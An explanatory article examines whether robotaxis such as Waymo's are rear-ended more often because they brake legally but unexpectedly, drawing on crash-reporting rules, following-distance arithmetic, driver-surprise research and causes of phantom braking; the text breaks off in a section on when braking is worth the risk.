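# Why robotaxis may be hit from behind while driving legally, and what the crash data show

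## What exactly is being claimed about robotaxis and rear-end crashes?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a set area and under set conditions, with no human responsible for the driving. Several companies run or test robotaxis on American streets. The best documented is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. By its own count, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, nearly all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Any fleet that drives that far in city traffic will have some front-to-rear crashes, commonly called rear-end crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the back of another. One worry is that robotaxis are more likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind. A robotaxi that strictly follows the traffic rules may brake where a human would not, and the driver behind, expecting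 it to keep going, may run into it.

At 4:20 one morning in November 2025, a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat entered a Los Angeles intersection on a yellow light, just as a bus finished a left turn in front of it. A cyclist riding against a red light came out from behind the bus and crossed the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked to a stop inside the intersection, and the car behind drove into the back of it. Nobody reported an injury, but the robotaxi was towed. These details come from Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), which the company had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The report is one party's account, doesn't establish fault, and leaves out what the driver behind saw. Still, someone who follows a car through a yellow light probably expects it to clear the intersection, and the bus may well have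 hidden the cyclist.

### Frequency, cause and legality

Readers of a story like that may conclude that robotaxis get rear-ended because they obey the law. That conclusion combines three claims.

There are three claims, and each can be true or false regardless of the other two. The frequency claim is that other vehicles rear-end robotaxis more often, per mile driven, than they rear-end human-driven cars. The cause claim is that this happens because of how robotaxis drive. The legality claim is that robotaxis break no traffic rules when they drive this way.

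The frequency claim could be true and the cause claim false, because taxi fleets operate on busy streets with cars close behind them, and any vehicle working those streets might be hit more often than the average car. A robotaxi's driving could also cause particular crashes while its overall rate stayed below the human one. This would happen if it occasionally braked for no reason and was hit, but otherwise slowed so early and smoothly that it avoided many crashes a human would have had. A robotaxi that stops in a lane where stopping is illegal may both break the law and cause a crash. If it is waiting at a red light and a driver looking at a phone hits it, it has broken no law and has not caused the crash in any meaningful sense.

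The cause claim is only worth arguing about if it compares the robotaxi's braking with what a careful human driver would have done in the same spot. The Waymo's braking did cause the Los Angeles crash in the thin sense that the car behind would not have hit it if it had kept going (though the robotaxi might then have hit the cyclist). But a careful human who saw a cyclist appear from behind a bus would probably have braked as early and as hard, so the crash is weak evidence for the cause claim, however well it fits the popular picture.

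A second case is less clear. In October 2025, a Waymo in San Mateo, California, stopped before an intersection where the traffic lights were out, and a car hit it from behind, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Whether the robotaxi's driving style contributed to the crash depends on what human drivers usually do at that intersection when the lights fail. If nearly all of them stop, the robotaxi did nothing unusual, but if many roll through, its full stop could be the kind of legal but unexpected behavior that the cause claim describes.

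Neither crash bears on frequency, since no single crash can. Frequency is a matter of counting, and it takes miles as well as crashes.

### Who hit whom, and who was driving

In the Los Angeles crash, the Waymo was the struck vehicle and the car behind it was the striking vehicle. These terms describe how the vehicles collided, not who was at fault. A car in the middle of a pile-up can be both struck and striking.

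The worry about robotaxis concerns only crashes in which they are hit from behind. A fleet's total of rear-end crashes is a poor guide to this because it also includes crashes in which the robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead. The useful measure is the struck rate, the number of times vehicles of a given kind are hit from behind per million miles they travel.

Even then, a comparison can go wrong by mixing crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a Waymo paper on how to measure human crash rates, that several earlier comparisons counted vehicles for robotaxis but crashes for human drivers. If every crash involved two cars, this would halve the human rate and make robotaxis look twice as bad by comparison. The opposite error is possible with rear-end crashes.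 Comparing robotaxis hit from behind with all human-driven cars in rear-end crashes, including those that did the hitting, roughly doubles the human figure.

It also matters whether anyone was in the driver's seat. In driverless operation, the seat is empty. Waymo calls this "rider-only", a slightly misleading name because many of these miles are driven without a rider, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). (All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund.) In test operation, the car drives itself, but a trained human sits at the wheel and can take over. In San Francisco in March 2022, for example, a Waymo with a test driver aboard remained stopped after its light turned green because a pedestrian was still in the crosswalk. After a brief pause, it began to move and the SUV behind ran into it, according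 to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2022).

Companies usually go from test to driverless operation in that order, and California insists on it. Under rules set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company starts with a safety driver, moves on to driverless testing, and only then applies to run a commercial service. For ordinary-sized vehicles it must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

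Results from test operation do not necessarily apply to driverless cars, because the test cars ran older software and had a human at the wheel who could make the outcome better or worse. The evidence on the frequency claim differs between the early test fleets and the current driverless ones, so a statement about "self-driving cars" is hard to check unless it specifies which kind.

### A share is not a rate

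A lot of confusion comes from a statistic that sounds damning, that in a large percentage of robotaxi crashes another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind. This percentage describes the mix of crashes a fleet has, so it can rise even when the risk of being hit from behind stays the same or falls.

Here is an invented example. Three fleets each drive 10 million miles.

| | Human-driven fleet | Robotaxi fleet A | Robotaxi fleet B |
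|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Hit from behind | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of crashes that are hits from behind | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| Struck rate per million miles | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Fleet A has eliminated most of its other crashes because it no longer runs red lights, drifts out of its lane or hits the car in front. Other drivers still rear-end it exactly as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, so these collisions now make up half of its crashes instead of a fifth. Fleet B is rear-ended half as often as the human-driven fleet, yet these collisions make up a larger share of its crashes than in either of the other two fleets.

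The share of crashes in which a robotaxi is hit from behind equals the rate of those crashes divided by the rate of all crashes, so it rises when other crashes become rarer, even if the robotaxi is hit from behind just as often. A fleet that never caused a crash would have only crashes that other people caused, and hits from behind would make up a large part of them. One would therefore expect a high share from a very safe robotaxi, but also from one that brakes erratically, so the share can't be used to distinguish between them.

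Raw counts also mislead, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will, other things equal, double its crashes. NHTSA publishes its robotaxi crash data on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it warns that the numbers are not adjusted for fleet size or distance driven.

### Two sets of books

Testing the frequency claim requires comparing the rate at which robotaxis are hit from behind with the rate for human drivers. The comparison is difficult because the two sets of crashes come from very different reporting systems.

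California has the older system for reporting robotaxi collisions. Since 2014 the state has made companies that test self-driving cars on public roads report their collisions on a form called OL 316. Under *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, a company on a testing permit, with or without a driver aboard, had ten days to report any collision that hurt or killed someone or damaged property, however slightly. The form records what each vehicle was doing beforehand ("stopped" and "slowing/stopping" are among the options), the type of collision, and whether the car was in autonomous or conventional mode. The mode matters because a collision can be in the state's files even if the software was not driving at the moment of impact. In one California DMV *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), for example, Waymo described a test driver in Los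 Angeles who took manual control, pulled out and hit a string of parked vehicles.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires the companies it names to report crashes in which the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. It defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage or injury. It also covers some crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision. Under the current version, a company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, which gives companies a good reason to report doubtful cases.

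For the first four years, operators reported almost any contact, as required. Teoh and colleagues found one report of a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Companies also filed the same event more than once. When the researchers cleaned the federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, they reduced 1,692 entries to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of those because the event was not really a crash, had not happened on a public road, or had happened while a human was driving.

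Human drivers' crashes, by contrast, mostly enter the statistics through police reports. These are typically required only when damage exceeds about $1,000, and drivers often fail to report even when required. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, written for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), estimates that about 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The unreported injury crashes tend to involve minor or moderate injuries.

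If 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, police files contain only 40 of every 100. Comparing police reports for human drivers with company reports for robotaxis would then make the robotaxis appear to crash two and a half times as often, even if both fleets had the same number of minor crashes. For injury crashes, the same calculation gives a factor of about one and a half. These are national estimates, and under-reporting may well differ from city to city, so multiplying by 2.5 won't reliably correct a local comparison. Low-speed rear-end crashes are also, very plausibly, among those that two human drivers are most likely to leave unreported.

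When researchers build a human benchmark, which is a human crash rate adjusted for the places and roads where robotaxis drive, they can narrow the reporting gap in several ways. They can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate. They can count only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, which are more often reported, though this leaves far fewer crashes to study. Or they can read each robotaxi report and judge whether the crash was police-reportable. Teoh and colleagues did this by asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same impact to an ordinary car, a judgment they admit is subjective.

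### The threshold since June 2025

The federal reporting rules changed on June 16, 2025, in a way that directly affects rear-end crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must still report within five days any crash in which someone dies or is taken to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car is hit. (The Los Angeles crash is on file because a vehicle was towed.) Companies must now report other crashes if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, they must report a crash only if the robotaxi was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

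If a car rolls into the back of a robotaxi at a red light and leaves a $600 dent, the company no longer has to report it, as it did before the change. The company still has to report the crash if the robotaxi rolls into the car and leaves the same dent.

NHTSA meant the limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi, as it explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May 2026 notice that left the order unchanged. The agency acknowledged that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but judged that reports of minor fender benders seldom help it find defects. That is a reasonable choice for a regulator looking for defects, but it makes the frequency claim harder to test, because the order now excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi while still covering those in which the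 robotaxi hits something else. Both the number and the share of struck-from-behind reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if the crashes themselves did not change.

The new threshold also doesn't make crash reports from robotaxis and human drivers comparable. Human drivers leave many crashes above $1,000 unreported. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis carry expensive external sensors, so a tap that would scuff an ordinary bumper can cause a large repair bill or put the car out of service.

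The federal order also does not require companies to report miles driven. NHTSA declined to add mileage because, it said, the program is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other operators release little or none, so most of what anyone can calculate about how often robotaxis are hit per mile applies only to Waymo. California's new rules, which the state adopted in April 2026 and is phasing in, will require companies to report miles traveled and hard braking.

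## What does the driver behind expect, and when does a surprise become a crash?

Distance, speed and brakes determine whether a driver who brakes late will crash, and simple arithmetic is enough to work it out. The claim about cause depends on what that driver expected, which is harder to determine and which crash reports seldom record.

### How people follow another car

Researchers usually describe the gap between two cars by its time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. A car traveling 16 meters behind another at 13.4 meters per second (30 mph) has a time headway of 1.2 seconds, so it will take that long to reach the spot where the other car's rear bumper is now.

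Drivers often learn to stay two or three seconds behind the car ahead, but many follow more closely. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018), which drew on recordings of everyday driving, reports a mean headway of 1.42 seconds on highways. Extreme headways were around 0.44 seconds on highways and 0.80 seconds on local roads. At 30 mph, 0.80 seconds is less than 11 meters, or a little over two car lengths.

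The same driver doesn't keep one headway for long, either. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, the gap a driver seemed to prefer varied more from one spell of following to the next than between drivers. Most people behind robotaxis probably tailgate at some times and follow safely at others, so it would be a mistake to divide them into tailgaters and safe drivers.

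Short headways mostly work because drivers look past the car in front instead of waiting for it to brake. *openACC* (2020), a set of road experiments with adaptive cruise control (which automatically holds a set gap to the car ahead), notes that attentive human drivers in congestion can see many vehicles ahead and so anticipate a slowdown much earlier. If brake lights come on four cars ahead, the follower assumes that the driver in front has also seen them and will soon slow down. If the road ahead is clear and the light is green, the follower assumes that the driver in front sees no reason to stop.

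This running prediction, which need not be conscious, is the follower's mental model of the car in front. It combines what the follower can see of the road, what the follower thinks the other driver has seen, and a sense of how drivers usually respond to what they see.

The following driver's mental model can fail because the car ahead is responding to something hidden from the follower, as the cyclist in the Los Angeles crash may have been. Human drivers surprise each other this way every day. The model can also fail when both parties see everything that matters but the car ahead responds as few human drivers would, for instance by braking for a pedestrian who is obviously just waiting at the curb.

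### When a late reaction becomes a crash

Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, *v*, and brake equally hard. From the moment each starts to brake, both need the same distance to stop, so these distances cancel out. What remains is the distance the follower covers before starting to brake, which is the speed multiplied by the follower's reaction time, *t*. The follower stops in time if

gap > *v* × *t*

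Dividing both sides by *v* gives a simpler rule: the time headway has to be longer than the reaction time. As long as the two cars brake equally hard, their initial speed and the quality of their brakes don't affect whether they touch.

The car above is following at 13.4 meters per second with a headway of 1.2 seconds, which leaves a gap of about 16 meters. If the robotaxi ahead makes an emergency stop, a driver who anticipates the braking and reacts in 0.8 seconds needs 10.7 meters of gap and stops with about 5 meters to spare. A driver who is surprised and reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 20.1 meters, about 4 meters more than is available.

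The impact speed does depend on how hard the cars brake. The follower needed another 4 meters to stop, so it hits the robotaxi at a speed equal to the square root of twice the braking rate times that missing distance. If both cars brake at 7 meters per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the follower hits the stopped robotaxi at about 7.5 meters per second (17 mph). If both brake at 4 meters per second squared, the impact speed is about 5.7 meters per second (13 mph).

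A difference of 0.7 seconds in reaction time separates the two outcomes, and a glance at a phone can easily take that long. A driver who would have reacted in 0.8 seconds but looked away for the first 0.7 ends up in the same crash as the surprised driver, with the same damage. This is one reason it is so hard to tell from a crash report whether the robotaxi's braking was unexpected or the driver behind wasn't looking.

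Two cars rarely brake equally hard. If the lead car brakes at a rate *a* and the follower at a rate *b*, the follower needs

gap > *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*a*)

The first term is the distance the follower travels before braking, the second is the follower's braking distance, and the third is the lead car's braking distance, which gives the follower more room because the lead car keeps moving forward as it stops.

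That formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it is only valid if they are closest together at the end. Sometimes they aren't. If the follower brakes harder than the lead car and would come to rest first (that is, if *t* + *v*/*b* is less than *v*/*a*), the gap shrinks until the follower has slowed to the lead car's speed, and then it opens up again. The closest approach comes at that moment, with both cars still moving, and the follower needs

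gap > *a* × *b* × *t*² / (2 × (*b* − *a*))

For a car going 30 mph with a gap of 16 meters, the formulas give these results.

| Reaction time | Robotaxi brakes at (m/s²) | Follower brakes at (m/s²) | Gap needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 7 | 7 | 10.7 m | Stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 7 | 7 | 20.1 m | Hits the robotaxi |
| 0.8 s | 8 | 6 | 14.5 m | Stops, barely |
| 1.5 s | 5 | 7 | 15.0 m | Stops, barely |
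| 1.5 s | 3 | 7 | 5.9 m | Stops easily |

The last row is the only one where the cars are closest before they stop. Comparing just their stopping positions would suggest that a 3-meter gap is enough, but a driver 4 meters behind would touch the robotaxi while both were still moving.

The bottom two rows matter most for the claim about what causes these crashes. A surprised driver with an ordinary gap can still avoid a crash by braking harder than the robotaxi. In this example, that works as long as the robotaxi brakes at no more than about 5.3 meters per second squared. So a robotaxi could often surprise the drivers behind it by slowing gently for no visible reason, and still rarely get hit. A crash requires firm braking and a short gap as well as surprise.

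Yimer, Wen and colleagues (2020) reached a more pessimistic result in *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance*. They modeled a human driver behind a driverless car that makes an emergency stop, used the same range of reaction times (0.8 to 1.5 seconds), and concluded that a two-second headway is safe only up to 45 km/h (28 mph). But the driverless car in their model has no braking distance. It stops instantly after covering the distance it would travel in 0.02 seconds. At 30 mph, a real follower would have nearly 13 meters more room to stop.

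Their arithmetic fits a driver who comes upon a robotaxi already stopped in the lane. The robotaxi then has no braking distance to subtract, so a driver at 30 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 33 meters to stop. When two cars creep around a corner at 3 meters per second (7 mph), a surprised driver behind needs only 4.5 meters between them. But people in a queue often leave less than that, and they may be looking left for a gap in the traffic when the car ahead stops again.

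### Reaction time depends on the situation

The calculation treats reaction time as a property of the driver, as researchers did for a long time. A much-cited 2000 review by Marc Green put it at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common ones, such as brake lights coming on, and 1.5 seconds for real surprises. If these times alone determined the outcome, anyone with a headway of 1.2 seconds would crash every time the car in front unexpectedly made an emergency stop.

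In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) checked these figures against 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Most came from SHRP 2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of 3,147 people, and the rest came from cameras in commercial fleets in the United States and Africa. For each event, the researchers used the acceleration record to work out when the driver began to brake, and the video to measure how fast the image of the lead vehicle was growing.

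This growth is called looming, and it is the main visual sign that a gap is closing. The researchers measured urgency by dividing the rate at which the image grows by its current size, which gives roughly the inverse of the time left until a collision. They found that drivers typically began to brake less than a second after urgency reached a certain level, and faster when it was greater. On their account, a driver in an emergency is reacting quite fast to looming, which takes a while to build up, rather than slowly to the brake lights.

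In the example, half a second after the robotaxi starts to brake at 7 meters per second squared, the 16-meter gap has shrunk by less than a meter, and at the current closing speed a collision is still more than 4 seconds away. After a full second, it is 1.8 seconds away. A follower who had no reason to expect a stop could therefore see little wrong in the first half second except the brake lights, which often call for nothing more than lifting a foot off the gas. A follower who expected the stop would not have waited for the robotaxi to loom larger.

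Looming is even harder to see from far away, because the image of the car ahead grows at a rate that falls with the square of the distance. A driver approaching a stationary car from far away may not notice for some time that it isn't moving.

Hard braking gives the following driver less time to respond, but it also makes the driver respond faster. It is uncertain how far this applies to robotaxis. The data include only crashes and close calls, so they omit drivers who responded without difficulty. The commercial-fleet recordings also exclude events in which the following vehicle was traveling below 15 km/h (9 mph), and much of the driving behind robotaxis in city traffic is about that slow.

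A family of models called evidence accumulation models puts the idea into mathematics. In the simplest version, evidence that something is wrong, *E*, changes over each small slice of time, d*t*, by

d*E* = *m* d*t* + noise

where *m* is the strength of the evidence coming in at that moment. Braking starts when *E* reaches a threshold. Strong evidence, such as fast looming, gets there sooner, and someone who half expects the stop has less far to go. The noise accounts for the fact that the same driver in the same situation doesn't always brake at the same instant.

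Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. In several comparisons, gradual accumulation of evidence explained when people respond better than fixed delays or simple thresholds did. But accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds of model. Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled data from all their participants, and most never tested their model on data that had not been used to fit it. The general idea looks sound, but predictions of when a particular driver will brake deserve much less trust.

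### Putting a number on surprise

Johan Engström, who co-wrote "A farewell to brake reaction times?", now works at Waymo, where he and his colleagues have built on the paper's idea. They measure response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver believed, rather than from an event a researcher has chosen, such as the brake lights coming on. If a car slows for a red light that everyone can see, its brake lights don't contradict what the driver behind expected, so it makes little sense to time the response from them. But if the same car brakes in the middle of an intersection on a green light, its brake lights are the first sign that the driver behind was wrong.

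To use this in practice, one needs a measure of how surprising an event is. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, got one from a neural network that had learned from real traffic to predict where road users will be in the next few seconds. The network doesn't give a single answer but a spread of possible positions, some more probable than others. The researchers compare the position the car actually reaches with the prediction from a second or so earlier. One of their measures, which they call residual information, is

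log (probability of the likeliest outcome ÷ probability of what happened)

The surprise is zero if the most likely thing happens and grows as the actual outcome becomes less probable. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 95% chance that the car ahead will carry on and a 5% chance that it will stop. (These numbers are invented.) If it stops, the surprise is log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9. If the traffic lights are out and the follower puts the chances at 60% and 40%, the surprise from the same stop is only about 0.4, because the follower was less sure that the car would carry on.

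The paper demonstrates the measures on two events that Waymo cars recorded but weren't involved in. In one, a car cut in front of another. In the other, a car stopped abruptly halfway through a right turn, and the driver behind had to respond. These two hand-picked events show that the measures can be calculated, but they don't show that the measures predict how people react, and the researchers did not time anyone's reactions. The network that stands in for the human driver also uses data from a Waymo's sensors, which may pick up a cyclist whom the driver behind can't see.

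Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Waymo and Delft University of Technology (2025) simulated the driver in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver follows a plan, such as holding its speed and staying in its lane, while the model repeatedly estimates how well the plan is likely to turn out. Each bad sign adds to a running total of surprise. When the total reaches a threshold, the model drops the plan and searches for a better one, which usually means braking, swerving or both.

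In one run, two cars were traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph) with a headway of 1.5 seconds when the lead car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise to change the plan, and 0.2 seconds to move the foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds. By the stopping condition, this driver has 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 meters, to spare if both cars brake equally hard.

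The researchers ran 896 such simulations with different speeds and gaps. As in earlier experiments with people, the simulated driver responded faster at shorter headways, but for headways from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds the response time stayed at around 1 second. The simulated driver crashed only at a headway of 0.5 seconds. If real drivers have a similar limit, someone who follows at half a second can't react quickly enough to avoid a crash, whatever the car in front is. Nobody has tested this on people at such short gaps. The agreement with the earlier experiments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the model by hand to reproduce human behavior in this scenario.

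The model's simulated driver starts out believing that other road users will follow traffic rules and social norms, and gives up that belief only when the evidence goes against it. On most roads, rules and norms agree. Where they differ, as at a stop sign that everyone rolls through, drivers probably expect others to follow the norm. A robotaxi that makes a full stop there would be obeying the law, but the driver behind would probably expect it to roll through.

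Waymo (2026) now uses a version of this model, called ReD (for Reference Driver), to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. ReD builds on NIEON, an earlier Waymo model of when an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict would react. Both are meant to represent a careful, competent human in the robotaxi's place. Testing whether a robotaxi's braking is hard for drivers behind it to handle would require putting the model in the car behind and making it represent an average driver instead of a careful one. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest scoring self-driving cars on how much they surprise others, both during development and while driving. Publishing such scores for robotaxi braking, alongside scores for human drivers on the same streets, would help this debate more than another model would.

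### Do people follow automated cars differently?

The analysis so far applies to any car in front, but people may leave a different gap behind a car that they know or sense is driving itself. By the stopping condition, each tenth of a second cut from that gap leaves them a tenth of a second less to react.

Most of the research so far suggests that drivers follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. For *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2019), Yalda Rahmati and colleagues at Texas A&M University had people follow the university's automated Chevy Bolt. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarizes the result as a statistically significant drop in headway compared with following a human-driven car. It cites the same finding from a Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues,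 and from a study by Wen and colleagues of the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recordings released by Waymo to researchers.

Recordings from another company's cars show the same pattern. In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud combined data from Lyft's self-driving cars with an older federal collection of traffic recordings. Human drivers' headways were shorter on average and varied less behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. The comparison partly spans two datasets, so differences between the roads or the years could be mistaken for a difference in behavior, although the model included road type, lane, time of day and data source.

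The smaller variance matters because crashes come from very short headways, not average ones. If headways behind an automated car are somewhat shorter on average but vary less, there could be fewer of the half-second gaps that leave no chance to react in time. Researchers therefore can't determine from the mean alone whether the danger has risen or fallen.

Drivers might follow an automated car more closely because they expect it to give way, or because it drives so smoothly that a shorter gap feels safe. Alhuraish and colleagues discuss both explanations for how drivers behave around Waymo cars. The difference matters for crashes because a driver who relies on the car's smoothness can predict it well until it brakes hard for something unusual, and by then the gap is already short.

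It is also possible that people respond to how the car drives without caring, or knowing, that it is automated. Testing this requires separating the car's looks from its driving. In the simulator study *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026), the lead vehicle looked either automated or human-driven and, independently of that, drove like one or the other. *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) examined the question on a real road, using an automated car that participants could recognize in some runs but not in others. In an earlier simulator study by Fuest and colleagues, marking the lead car as automated made little difference, and how it drove mattered more. If so, changing how a robotaxi drives would do more to change followers'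 behavior than labeling it as automated.

All of these experiments are small. Zhao and colleagues recruited ten drivers, who did 14 runs each at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Soni's field test had 18 participants, and a human drove the supposedly automated car. Simulator studies are somewhat larger, with 40 drivers in Calvi, D'Amico and colleagues' *Driving simulator study for the effects of autonomous vehicles on drivers behaviour* and 72 in *Car-Following Behavior of Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed-Flow Traffic*. The 72 drivers encountered automated vehicles with three control settings, including one that damps a disturbance as it travels back through traffic and one that amplifies it. Because automated cars can drive differently from one another, a result for a university's Chevy Bolt in 2019 may not hold for a Waymo in 2026.

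Not all the evidence points toward shorter gaps. In *Automated-Truck Penetration*, the simulator study from November 2026, drivers spent 18.1% of their following time at short gaps when more of the trucks around them were automated, compared with 28.5% when fewer were. Motorway trucks differ greatly from city taxis, and the change seems to have come from whom drivers chose to follow and how closely, not from a fixed habit of treating automated vehicles differently. Still, the result is enough to rule out a general rule that people follow any automated vehicle more closely.

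Drivers who cut in ahead of a robotaxi may also behave differently. Alhuraish and colleagues studied cut-ins using 25,906 short scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Human drivers left a median gap of 7.58 meters when they cut in ahead of the Waymo, compared with 9.57 meters ahead of another human-driven vehicle. The difference remained when the researchers compared only events at similar speeds. After a cut-in, the Waymo also slowed down more, by a median of 2.4 km/h in two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. This suggests that a driver cutting in could also cause a robotaxi to brake when the driver behind it doesn't expect it.

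However, a slowdown of 2.4 km/h would hardly trouble anyone, and the danger of these cut-ins is easy to overstate. In 91% of cases, the vehicle that cut in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing. Gaps under 5 meters were also rarer ahead of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). The distances need checking, because the paper reports a median of 12.1 meters for the smallest separation during the maneuver, which is larger than the separation it reports partway through and should not be.

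These experiments don't measure how drivers react once they are used to robotaxis. Participants encounter an automated car for an hour or so, and many have never followed one before. A San Francisco commuter who follows a Waymo most mornings has had time to learn where it hesitates, and may well react to its braking sooner than to a human driver's. That commuter could keep a shorter gap without the added risk that a visitor from a city without robotaxis would face at the same distance.

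## Why might a robotaxi brake where a human driver would not?

Before a robotaxi brakes, its software has to detect an object, classify it, predict how it will move and choose a maneuver. (Some newer systems merge these steps in a single neural network, which still has to solve the same problems.) Human drivers do this too, mostly without noticing, and can reach a different result at any step.

### From sensing to braking

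Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, equip their cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Steam from a manhole reflects some of those pulses, so in the lidar data it can resemble a solid object in the lane. A human driver sees at a glance that it is steam. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (2024), by Berge, de Winter and colleagues, describes a similar problem with plants. The operators of one automated shuttle had to cut the tall grass beside its route because the grass kept triggering the emergency brake.

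Ignoring anything that looks like vapor is also unsafe. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on 105 driverless robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes (Zoox, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

After detecting an object, the software has to work out what it is, because that determines how bad a collision would be. A plastic bag blowing across the road is no reason to brake hard, but a rock of the same size may be. Humans usually recognize a bag by the way it drifts, but software that mistakes it for something solid may make an emergency stop.

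A robotaxi's software can also underestimate the harm an object would do. In 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a utility pole. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, discusses Waymo's recall report in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024). One condition for such a crash was that the software had given the wooden pole a low "damage score", which rated it as something that would do little harm.

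A pedestrian standing at the curb is easy to detect and classify, but it is hard to predict whether they will step into the road. Most human drivers will keep going if the pedestrian is facing away from the road and chatting with a friend. A robotaxi's software estimates the probability that the pedestrian will step out. If it is worse than a human at interpreting posture and gaze, it will brake for some people who were not going to cross.

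In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, describes a prediction error that led to a crash. In June 2022, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car in the right lane would turn. That car was going too fast to turn, and it continued straight and hit the Cruise, injuring people in both cars. A driver following the Cruise through the turn would have been just as surprised by the stop, and could have hit it from behind.

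A robotaxi's software may assign probabilities to dozens of things that could go wrong before it chooses a maneuver. Human drivers never consciously consider most of the unlikely ones. A developer has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before the car ignores it.

### Mistaken, justified and cautious braking

A driver following a robotaxi sees the same brake lights and closing gap whether the robotaxi is braking for a bag or for a child. The reason for braking doesn't affect whether that driver can stop in time, but it matters a great deal in judging whether the robotaxi should have braked.

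Unneeded braking, often called phantom braking, is braking for something that turns out not to be a hazard. The simplest cause is misclassification, such as when the software mistakes a bag for a rock. Better software would avoid this braking with no downside.

A robotaxi can also brake for a real hazard that the driver behind can't see. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a Waymo passing a line of stopped vehicles at 17 mph when a student got out of one and hurried across its path. The Waymo braked but still hit the student, who fell and then walked to the curb. The Waymo was right to brake as hard as it did, but a driver following closely might well have been surprised and hit it, because that driver probably would not have seen the student until too late.

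Cautious braking is harder to judge. Suppose a child is standing at the curb with a ball, and the software correctly estimates a 2% chance that the child will run into the road. If the robotaxi slows every time, the braking will turn out to be unneeded 49 times out of 50. Slowing may still be the right decision all 50 times, and a careful human would probably do it too.

If a robotaxi brakes when nothing is there, or for a pedestrian who never steps out, that doesn't prove the software made a mistake. To tell whether it did, one would have to know what the sensors picked up and what probabilities the software assigned, and a crash report that says the robotaxi "slowed for a pedestrian" doesn't include that information.

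### When is braking worth the risk?

Suppose the software has only two options, to brake hard or to carry on. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, and *q* the chance that another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind if it brakes. The robotaxi should brake if

*p* × (harm of hitting the object) > *q* × (harm of being hit from behind)

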